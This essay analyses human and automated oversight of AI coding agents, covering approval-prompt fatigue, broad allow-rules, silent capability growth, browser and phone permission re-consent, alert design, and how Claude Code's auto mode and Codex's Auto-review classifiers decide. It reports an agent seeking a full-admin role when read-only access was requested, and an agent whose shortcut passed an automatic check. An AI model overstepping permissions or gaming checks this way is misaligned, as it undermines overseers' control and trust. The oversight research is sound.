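Anthropic has some evidence from people with a real stake in the outcome. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is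 arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The experiment did not compare dangerous commands that used familiar capabilities with ones that used new capabilities. Claude Code can run shell commands from the start, so the result measures inattention rather than the effect of adding capabilities without telling reviewers. It still suggests that a warning about new capabilities may help little if reviewers remain inattentive. If a warning doubled a reviewer's chance of recognising a danger but did not change her attention, the catch rate late in a session would rise only from 5% to 10%.

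The same method could directly measure how silent expansion affects the catch rate. The dangerous prompt would involve a capability the agent had just gained, and only half of the testers would know about the change. If not knowing cut the catch rate from 13.6% to 6.8%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 310 testers in each group, and Anthropic had more than enough.

### Why plans get more scrutiny

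In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This does not by itself show that they are careless, because if one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

A more informative comparison is with plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but does not explain why. One likely reason is that plans are much rarer than prompts. They are also in ordinary language and concern what the user wants, whereas judging a shell command takes technical knowledge. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little, because no work has begun and the agent can propose another, while refusing a command interrupts work under way.

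Many of the rejections are probably about taste or efficiency, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch problems. But it shows that Claude Code's users push back when they get a question they can answer. This is promising for silent expansion. The office manager could understand a plan that included "invite the forty clients", and would learn from it that her calendar agent can now send invitations.

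Reviewing a plan works only if the plan mentions the new capability and the agent follows it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap," in which an agent can misread the goal when it plans, then depart from the plan when it acts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A reviewer who approves a good plan may therefore pay less attention to the commands that follow.

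### Permissions that users grant themselves

A user who tires of prompts can write an *allow-rule*, a stored permission that lets Claude Code run a class of commands without asking again. By June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. Some of these rules are narrow, such as permission to run a program that formats code. But 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that permit nearly as much.

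These 43% had allowed any command that starts an *interpreter*, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. A user might write such a rule because the agent keeps asking to run her Python tests. But a Python program can also delete a folder, read stored passwords, contact an outside server or start other programs. With this rule, the user gets a prompt if the agent tries to delete a folder with an ordinary shell command, but not if it writes and runs a short Python script that deletes the same folder. The user therefore gets to review almost nothing that the agent does through Python.

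Of the 49.5% of users who wrote rules, subtracting the 5% and the 43% leaves 1.5% who kept all their rules narrow. That is about 3% of the users who wrote rules. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Separately, 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips all permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

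The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw every dangerous command, so they probably caught a larger share than equally attentive users would in normal use. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over all sessions, and users saw no prompts in a quarter of those sessions, the catch rate would fall from 13.6% to about 10%. Allow-rules would lower it further.

In these cases the user expands the agent's action space herself, whereas the calendar update expanded it silently. But she may not realise how much she has permitted, and the same rule can let the agent do more later if a new model writes better scripts.

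Anthropic evidently considers interpreter rules too broad, since auto mode ignores them to keep commands from bypassing the automated reviewer. The rules apply again when the user returns to approving by hand, even though people depend on the prompts in that mode. Anthropic also warns that its list of such rules can never be complete. A safer design would ignore these rules in every mode and offer the user a narrower one, such as permission to run a single test script. Even that permission would have to lapse when the script changed, because the agent can edit it.

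### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns (stretches of work the agent does before it stops) in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

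Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* suggests that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when needed. This is a form of supervisory control, and it may use attention better than hundreds of prompts do. Users aren't prompted to interrupt, so when they do, they have usually noticed something.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns does not prove that experienced users watch more closely. They may give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. Their turns may also be longer because the agent no longer stops for approval. If turns last twice as long, a user who is as likely as before to interrupt in any given minute will interrupt almost 10% of them instead of 5%. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from users finding a setting they already wanted.

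Interrupting is also a poor safeguard against new capabilities. A prompt appears before the agent acts, but a user who is only watching may not see a command until it runs. She also has to recognise from the agent's output that something is wrong, which is harder if she doesn't know the agent has the capability.

### Rubber-stamping in Poland and at Cigna

Offices had trouble with automatic approval long before coding agents. In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on 24 questions. About a third ended up in the third group, which lost access to most forms of help. The program only recommended a group, and a counsellor could change it.

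Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that counsellors changed 0.58% of the program's results. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, so many of them knew how and were willing. But counsellors had to write a justification only when they disagreed with the program, and only then did the software warn them that it recorded every change. They also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in.

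The low rate of changes makes the counsellors look more passive than they were, because they could also influence the result by choosing which answers to tick. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so some counsellors chose the nearest answer, while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third group whatever the score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks let the computer decide, but others treated its result as part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the person wanted. As with the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, the number of overrides alone does not show how much thought people gave to their decisions.

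The second case comes from American health insurance. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that a system at the insurer Cigna let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. The doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected about 60,000 in a month. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats what a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica: "We literally click and submit." He said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

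The time per claim shows that no medical review took place, but not how many rejections were wrong. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter to Cigna, which noted that about 80% of appealed denials in another part of Cigna's business were overturned. Patients probably appeal the denials that look weakest, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be much lower.

These cases have different causes. The testers saw the dangerous command and mostly approved it, which closer attention might have prevented. Cigna's doctors did not have the patient's file open, so closer attention to the screen would not have helped. The Polish counsellors met the person and could disagree, but disagreeing took more work and left a record. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish program, likewise concludes that oversight is shaped by policy, organisation, professional norms and technology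 as well as the limits of human thinking.

In Claude Code, as in the Polish program, agreeing is the easier choice. Approving takes a keystroke, while refusing holds up the user's own work. But a bad approval can hurt the user herself, whereas the counsellor and the Cigna doctor mostly decided about other people.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses arrangements in which a person formally decides but in practice follows the system. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to assume that the system decides alone and design their oversight accordingly. For a company that uses coding agents, this could mean withholding the customer database password from the agents instead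 of relying on a programmer to reject a command that would erase the database.

### What prompts leave out

Even an attentive reviewer may not learn enough from a prompt. Passi and Singh, who work with the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

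An approval prompt would probably not have helped, because running a script to analyse flies is harmless and the fault was in the method. Dangerous actions can be hard to judge for a similar reason. For example, each command may be safe on its own, but together they publish a director's whereabouts.

Showing the reviewer everything does not solve the problem either. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer was the names of two cities, and to reach it the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

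A well-chosen signal can work much better. In another task, an agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong. He could see this at a glance, but only because he knew how flies walk. But the graph would still look plausible if every label were shifted by one frame, which would happen if the agent confused a programming language that counts video frames from zero with one that counts from one.

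Passi and Singh think effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. They find that companies that build agents mostly provide intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The evidence comes from one laboratory and some interviews, so it does not show how often agents make such mistakes. The scientists were also evaluating agents, so they had a reason to look closely that ordinary users lack.

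### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

Ryo's graph helps only a person who knows the subject. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people lose this kind of knowledge by working with agents. In their account, people who delegate a task practise it less, so they become worse at judging whether someone else has done it well. Newcomers may never learn it. People who delegate also understand the situation less well, as Endsley and Kiris's participants did under full automation, and so they approve more readily.

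In the last step, the approvals affect the agent, because developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next user even less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as possible and don't claim that anyone has observed it in full.

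The evidence for the first steps of the argument comes mostly from other kinds of work, such as studies of people who write essays with a chatbot. Anthropic's experiment supports only part of it. A fall from 17% to 5% within one session fits fatigue or habit, but one session is too short for programmers to lose the skill of reading commands. The difference matters because a break can restore attention but not knowledge. To show that skills erode, researchers would have to test the same programmers over months and compare them with a group that worked without agents.

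Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents improve too fast for people to catch up. The second reply is stronger when an agent's capabilities expand silently, since a user may adapt perfectly to an earlier version of the agent. The objection still has some force, because experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervise, though nobody knows whether they catch more problems.

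Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that people seldom read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no screen design fully prevents exhaustion after a long session. The third objection is that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that a model trained on the approval of inattentive people may learn to please them rather than behave well.

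In Anthropic's results, the automated reviewer caught almost everything that people caught. This weakens the case for having people check individual commands, but not the case for having them decide what the agent should do, as they do with plans. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for properties that need no human judgement.

### Friction, rotation and planted errors

Their remedies are meant to keep reviewers alert and skilled. One is deliberate friction, which makes approval require thought. A reviewer might have to write down her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This reverses the Polish arrangement, in which only disagreement required a written reason.

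Developers will tolerate friction only if it is rare. Anthropic estimates that they answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. If each of 200 prompts took 15 seconds longer, a developer would lose 50 minutes a day and have good reason to write more allow-rules. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest reserving people's attention for consequential actions and letting them review related changes together. They also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance. An agent's first use of a new capability would be a good place for friction, since it happens only once per capability.

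Rotation can move people between tasks, which preserves attention, or between doing a task with an agent and doing it alone, which also preserves skill. Companies can also separate roles, so that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. This is easier for a bank than for a programmer who works alone and is both user and reviewer.

The remedy that bears most directly on the catch rate is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer finds them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors *canaries*. If a reviewer misses them, her employer can give her a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test with one planted error per person, which is enough to estimate the average of a large group but not to judge an individual reliably. With five errors per person, an employer could set a simple threshold, such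 as two misses. A reviewer who normally catches 90% of errors would miss two or more about 8% of the time, while one who catches half would do so 81% of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that using planted errors to monitor reviewers is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the results to judge performance, and that people may learn to look for the test instead of real danger. The errors must also be harmless if someone approves them, which Anthropic ensured by changing only the text on the screen.

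Some of the planted requests would also have to use capabilities the agent has gained since it was approved, because testing only the old ones would not reveal that its capabilities had grown without the reviewer knowing. A reviewer who catches familiar errors but misses new ones needs to be told what has changed, and a break would not help her.

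## Alerts and renewed consent when permissions grow

Reviewers can watch for an agent's new powers only if someone tells them about those powers. Web browsers have dealt with a similar problem for years with extensions, which are small programs that add functions such as ad blocking. An extension's developer can send an update to every user at once. When an update needs more access, Google's Chrome browser often requires *re-consent*, meaning the user must approve again before the new permissions take effect.

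### When Chrome asks again

Each extension lists the permissions it wants. Some cover functions, such as reading the browsing history, and others cover websites, such as every page on google.com. Most have a warning, a short text that describes what the permission allows. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a document from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains how the browser handles an update:

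1. Chrome reads which permissions the new version requires.
2. It compares the warnings for these permissions with the warnings for everything the user has already granted.
3. If there is no new warning, the new version simply runs.
4. If there is one, Chrome disables the whole extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and switch it back on.

Google's *Permission warning guidelines* also tell developers that the extension stays off until the user accepts the new permissions. A user who ignores the notice loses the extension but takes no new risk. Under this rule, the office manager's calendar tool would have stopped working after the update until she agreed to let it send invitations.

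Chrome compares warnings rather than permissions, so an extension can gain some permissions without asking the user. Permissions that Chrome's developers consider relatively harmless, such as storing data, have no warning. Chrome also leaves out a warning if a broader one already covers it. For example, an extension that can read the whole browsing history can add access to the list of most visited sites without a new warning. This is reasonable, since the user has already accepted broader access.

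Chrome can also let an extension regain a permission without asking the user, because it compares the new version with everything the user has ever granted and not revoked, even if the previous version no longer used it. Suppose version 1 of an extension can read the browsing history, version 2 gives up that permission and version 3 takes it back. Chrome asks for consent from people who started with version 2, but not from those who installed version 1, perhaps years earlier. Those earlier users once agreed, but may now think the extension cannot read their history.

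Chrome can also ask users to approve an extension again when its permissions have not grown. If a user signs in on a second device that has a newer version than the one she approved, Chrome may disable the extension there because it cannot determine whether the new version asks for more. Idrees (2025), in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, complained that an update had disabled an extension for all its users although it did not request access to any new sites. The cause is unclear, but users who see unnecessary requests learn that the notice means little.

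### New behaviour and new owners

A permission limits what an extension may do, and the developer decides what it does within that limit. An extension with permission to change every web page can block adverts at first and, after an update, copy passwords. Its permissions have not changed, so Chrome does not ask the user to consent again.

Chrome's rule also does not cover a change of owner. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher John Tuckner bought an extension called Website Blocker for $50, paid a $5 fee to transfer it to himself and changed it to redirect traffic. He said it was "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension changes owners.

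Criminals appear to have done the same. The Hacker News (2026) reports that QuickLens, an image-search extension with 7,000 users, got a new owner on 1 February 2026 and a malicious update on 17 February. The search still worked, but the extension now removed security protections from every page and fetched code from an outside server every five minutes. This code never appeared in the extension's files, so even an expert inspecting the update would have seen only a function that creates images.

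TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* reports that the QuickLens update also expanded the extension's permissions, which makes it an imperfect example of new behaviour under old permissions. Some users may therefore have seen a notice and accepted it. But that notice would have described the permissions, not the new owner, which is what should have worried users. An agent's tools can also change owners, so an alert for agents should name a new supplier even when the tool's permissions stay the same.

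### Why developers ask for too much

Developers lose users when they have to ask for consent again. Samuel Maddock, who lost 50,000, explains in a blog post that he wanted his extension's website to open two pop-up windows at once. The only permission that allowed this covered more than he needed, and its warning described that broader access. He withdrew the change and made the permission optional, but kept losing users for another 12 hours while he waited for Google to approve the correction. Some of the lost users probably refused the new permission, and others may never have noticed that the extension was off.

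Other developers know about this risk. Flo (2023), in *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*, asked on a Chromium forum how many users they would lose after an upcoming permissions change. Lobanov (2025), in *Extension new permissions*, asked on the same forum whether every new permission triggers a prompt. Oliver Dunk replied that Chrome doesn't show one if the user has already agreed to a broader permission.

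A developer can therefore avoid later prompts by asking for broad access at the start. In an invented example, a broad request puts off 5% of potential users at installation, while each later warning loses 10% of existing ones. A developer who expects to need more access twice would keep 95% of users by asking for everything at once, and 81% (0.9 × 0.9) by asking only when necessary. The broad request keeps more users whenever it puts off fewer people than the later warnings would together.

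Google tries to counter the incentive to ask for broad permissions. It allows only permissions that support an extension's main function, and tells developers that people are more likely to install extensions that ask for little. It also recommends optional permissions, like the one Maddock switched to. An extension requests these when the user reaches a feature that needs them, and adding one in an update never disables the extension. The developers' complaints show that the incentive exists, but not how many developers act on it. It may be stronger for agents, because a supplier often cannot predict which access an agent will need, and "full access to your mailbox" covers every case.

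### Android's permission groups

Since version 6 of Android, Google's phone operating system, apps have had to request each sensitive permission when they need it, but Android sorts related permissions into groups. Once the user has granted one permission in a group, an update can add others from the same group without a prompt. Google's *Permissions on Android* explains that groups reduce the number of permission dialogs, and warns developers that permissions can move between groups without notice.

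*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) gives an example much like the calendar tool. A security app asks for permission to read text messages so that it can find login codes. A later update adds permission to send messages, which Android grants silently because both permissions are in the same group. A criminal who takes over the app can then send messages to premium-rate numbers. To see whether this still happens, the researchers installed pairs of test apps on phones running Android 16. In all nine groups of sensitive permissions, the update gained the extra permission with no dialog or notice.

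They also examined 2.24 million apps for which they had more than one version. In 381,026 of them (17%), at least one update added a permission from a group the app already used. In 26,430 cases, an app that could read the phone's status became able to make calls, and in 1,057, an app that could read text messages became able to send them.

The 17% figure overstates the present risk. It counts the permissions apps requested, but Android grants an added permission silently only if the user had already approved another in the same group. For 23% of the apps whose permissions expanded, the two versions came from different app stores and may have been regional variants. Such updates have also become rarer. About 22,000 apps had one in 2016, compared with between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024.

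Akanji and colleagues classed 98.4% of the apps that expanded as benign, counting an app as malicious only if at least 20 antivirus programs flagged it. Malicious apps were somewhat more likely to expand, mainly because they requested more permissions in the first place. As with agents' tools, most silent growth comes from ordinary development.

A user who does discover a new permission may be unable to revoke it without revoking others. Android can request access to photos and videos separately, but its settings have one switch for both, so a user who wants to revoke access to her videos must also revoke access to her photos.

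Apps can also reach sensitive data through other apps. Developers can define their own permissions to guard the data their app shares, but Android grants these to any app that requests them unless the developer chooses a stricter setting. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one could read the other's data this way. They tested 39 pairs on a phone, and in every one, a test app with no sensitive permissions could read data such as contacts, messages or login credentials. An alert based only on the permissions of the app reading the data would miss this, just as it would miss an agent that cannot open the directors' calendars but can ask another agent to read them.

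The researchers also built an app that compares permissions before and after each update and notifies the user of any that were added silently. On one phone with 214 apps, it sent 23 notices in 96 days, or about seven a month. A single popular tool server would produce about as many if the user had to approve every change to its tools. Nobody has yet tested how people respond to these notices.

### Whether people read permission notices

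Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users and ran a laboratory study to find out whether people paid attention to them. Their co-author Egelman (2012) reported in a presentation that 17.5% of survey respondents claimed to look at permissions. Of the laboratory participants, 17% looked at them during installation and 42% did not know they existed.

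These people saw the list every time they installed an app, and they wanted the app. A notice that appears only after a change, and switches something off, might get more attention. Researchers could test this with the method used by Cao (2020), who recruited 1,780 people in ten countries to install an app that recorded their permission decisions for 30 days and questioned them on the spot. That study covered ordinary requests, not update notices.

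Other evidence suggests that people overlook new information in a familiar window. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) cites an online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% immediately recognised the change. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut this share by two thirds. People would probably also overlook a new power that an agent announced in its usual approval prompt.

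Such an alert would achieve little under the catch rates assumed earlier (0.24 for known powers and 0.08 for silently gained ones). If 17% of reviewers read it and then judged the new power as accurately as a familiar one, the average catch rate would rise from 0.08 to 0.11.

### Repeated warnings

*Habituation* is the weakening of attention to a repeated signal. Vance and colleagues observed it directly by showing 15 people computer warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half always looked the same, while the others changed, for example by turning red, showing a symbol or jiggling. With repetition, activity in the brain's visual areas declined and people's eyes stopped at fewer points. Both declines were smaller for the warnings that changed. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall loss.

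The same researchers then tested behaviour by asking students to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. The students used their own phones and downloaded the apps from what looked like an independent app store. They were supposed to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and they passed a quiz on this list before they started. The 102 students included in the analysis saw about five permission warnings a day.

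| Warning design | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

The students knew which permissions were forbidden, so ignorance did not cause the decline. The difference between the two groups probably came from attention. Some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, but this was equally true of both groups. After a break of a day or more, the odds that a student would reject a risky app were about 2.2 times as high, though this result was only just significant. A break might also have helped Anthropic's testers recover, since they refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

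In the experiment, the warning's appearance changed at random, whether or not the app was risky. If every approval prompt for an agent looks new, a reviewer cannot tell by appearance which one involves a new power. It might work better to keep ordinary prompts plain and reserve a distinctive design for changes in what the agent can do, but nobody has tested this.

Hospital software gives doctors far more warnings than the students saw. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why doctors ignore so many of them. One is overload, where doctors get more alerts than they can sort into useful and useless. The other is desensitisation, where alerts lose their effect as doctors get used to them. The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centres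 in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about things like vaccinations and tests.

The results supported the overload explanation. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept a given reminder, so two more would roughly halve it (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats (the same reminder about the same patient within a year). The number of patients or visits made no difference. Of six new reminders followed over time, only one lost its effect after an early peak. It was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then.

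Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, particularly among clinicians who already received thousands. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their study did not assign clinicians different numbers of reminders, so other differences in the clinicians' work may explain part of the result. Ignoring a reminder is also often correct, for instance when the doctor has information that the software lacks.

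The hospital records and the students' behaviour have different explanations, but both suggest sending few alerts and not repeating them. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder dismissed 88% of its repeats for the same patient. A reviewer who has refused an agent a new power would probably refuse again, or accept only to stop being asked, so the software should record her refusal and not ask again.

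### Showing what has changed

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a visible change, especially after looking away. It is a serious problem for naval officers who track aircraft on a screen. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, by Smallman and St. John, summarises two experiments on how to help them. In the first, people who saw only the current map correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do much better, and their confidence fell by 26% after they tried.

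*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) describes the second experiment. Thirty-five people watched about 50 simulated aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft approaching the ship or suddenly losing height. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session while the aircraft kept moving. Each person used one of five displays.

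| Display | Significant changes reported | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Current map only | 60% | Slow, with many errors |
| Map with a fast replay of the interruption | 60% | Slower than no aid for changes that were hard to see |
| Replay that marked each changed aircraft | Almost 80% | People kept using the replay throughout |
| Current map that marked each changed aircraft | Few missed | The most errors of any display |
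| List stating what had changed and when | 100% | 57% faster than no aid, with the fewest errors |

Only seven people used each display, but the differences were large. The marked map showed that an aircraft had changed but not how, so people often guessed wrong. The notice that an MCP server sends when its tools change has the same fault, since it shows only that the list is different. Replay resembles giving a reviewer the full record of what an agent did. People liked replay and kept using it, though the plain version did not help them find more changes.

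The list does not always help. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, gave a similar list to 25 students who also had to judge how dangerous each aircraft was and fire missiles at hostile ones. These students missed 14.9% of critical changes, while 26 students without the list missed 13.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The students with the list found the work more demanding, and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often. They looked at the list only 2.4% of the time.

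When Vallières and colleagues gave the same list to students whose only task was to spot changes, it helped them miss fewer changes and respond faster. The list's effect therefore depended on whether people had other work. Its design may also have contributed, because it included every change, three quarters of which did not matter, and made no sound when a new one appeared. The list in the earlier experiment contained only significant changes and came with a sound. People who delegate work to an agent usually have other work to do, so they probably would not read a settings page that lists every change.

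### Designing an alert for agents

Based on these studies, a capability-change alert for the office manager might read:

> The calendar tool can now send invitations. When you approved it, it could only read calendars. Your "always allow" rule still covers reading, but not sending, which is off until you turn it on. If you do, the tool could, for example, invite all forty clients to a meeting.

Researchers have tested some of these features in other settings, but not the alert as a whole.

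| Feature | Evidence | How far it supports the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The difference from what the reviewer last approved | St. John and colleagues; Vallières and colleagues | Tested on naval displays, where it helped people with no other task |
| An example of what is now possible | Solomon and colleagues' experiment with updated agents | Tested for changes in behaviour; an inference for new permissions |
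| Which earlier approvals no longer hold | Coding tools that keep an approval when the tool behind it changes | Inference |
| Off until someone answers | Chromium | In use for extensions; its effect on people's choices is an inference |
| A design that ordinary prompts do not have | Vance and colleagues | Changing designs tested; reserving one for new powers is an inference |

The alert should compare the tool with what the manager last approved, because comparing it only with the previous version could hide gradual growth. If one update lets the tool draft invitations, another lets it save them and a third lets it send them, each change looks small. Chrome avoids this by comparing an update with everything the user has ever granted, but this lets an abandoned permission return without an alert. An agent's software could instead cancel a permission when the tool stops using it, though it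 would have to ask again if the tool needed the permission later. This would also weaken the incentive to request broad access at the start, since unused access would lapse.

The example has to show the most serious effect the change could have, like the comparisons that best helped participants in Solomon and colleagues' study spot harmful updates. A supplier would naturally choose a flattering example, such as sending one invitation to a colleague, so the reviewer's own software should write the example, using the number of clients in her address book.

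The statement about earlier approvals is necessary because she may not remember them. Without it, she could reasonably think that "always allow" still means what it meant when she ticked it. The software must also enforce the statement, or the agent will still be able to send under the old rule.

Leaving a new power off by default protects people who never read the alert. Suppose 40% of reviewers never switch the power on, and the rest catch 11% of the dangerous actions that use it, as in the earlier calculation. If agents would otherwise attempt such actions equally often for every reviewer, about 47% would be stopped (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.11). The 40% is invented, but the example shows why the default can matter more than the alert's wording.

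When an agent's permissions grow, only the new permission should be off until the user approves it. Chrome disables the whole extension, so a user who needs it has a strong reason to accept without reading the request. If the calendar tool could still read but not send, the manager could postpone her decision without losing any existing function. Chrome's optional permissions already work this way.

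The alert should also come at a useful moment. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's file, because they had opened it for another reason. The manager will probably judge the new power better if the alert appears when the agent is first about to send an invitation than if it appears when she starts work in the morning. If she is away, the invitation can wait.

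An alert can report only changes that software can detect. In the naval experiments, the computer could detect every change because the researchers had programmed them. An agent's software can compare its tools, permissions and suppliers with an earlier record, but it has no such record of what a better model has learned to do or which harmless actions the agent might combine. There is also no switch that turns off only the new skill. These kinds of growth therefore require a check on the actions themselves.

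## Automated reviewers that decide what people see

Automated reviewers, such as Claude Code's auto mode and the one OpenAI offers for its own coding agent, can catch dangers that an alert about permissions would miss. They also decide which actions a person hears about.

### How auto mode and Auto-review work

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains how auto mode handles an action:

1. If a stored rule allows or forbids the action, or always requires a prompt, Claude Code follows the rule.
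2. Otherwise, the agent may read files and edit files in the project folder, with some exceptions.
3. A second model, the classifier, judges everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and outside tools.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. It reasons about an action in detail only if this check flags it, and then makes the final decision. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful, and tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

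The default rules block actions that destroy data, send it outside the organisation, weaken security or bypass other people's review. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it. An agent can therefore expand permissions through its own actions, and checking those actions can prevent this.

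Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. It works there without review, but when it asks to go beyond these limits, a second agent decides whether to allow it, considering what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the second agent reviews blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites, among other things.

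| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading files and editing project files | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the reviewing model receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's updates and tool results |
| What it blocks | Data loss, leaks, weaker security, bypassed review | Leaks, searches for passwords, weaker security, irreversible damage |
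| When it turns to a person | When the agent asks, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent finds no safer way; the agent has to stop after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Broad allow-rules | Auto mode ignores them | OpenAI advises users not to write them |

OpenAI has reason to give this advice, because a sizable minority of its users let Codex run every command that starts with "python", according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

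They also illustrate how rarely people are involved. Out of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases, so the user had to answer 3 questions instead of 720. At that rate, safety depends almost entirely on the sandbox and the automated reviewer.

The few questions that reach a person may be hard. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user to decide on the kind of action it just refused. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people approved most dangerous commands. They might read more carefully when a prompt is rare and follows several blocks, but nobody has published a test of this. OpenAI gives users less power at this point. They can request one retry of a refused action, but Auto-review checks it again and may still refuse.

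### Catch rates and false alarms

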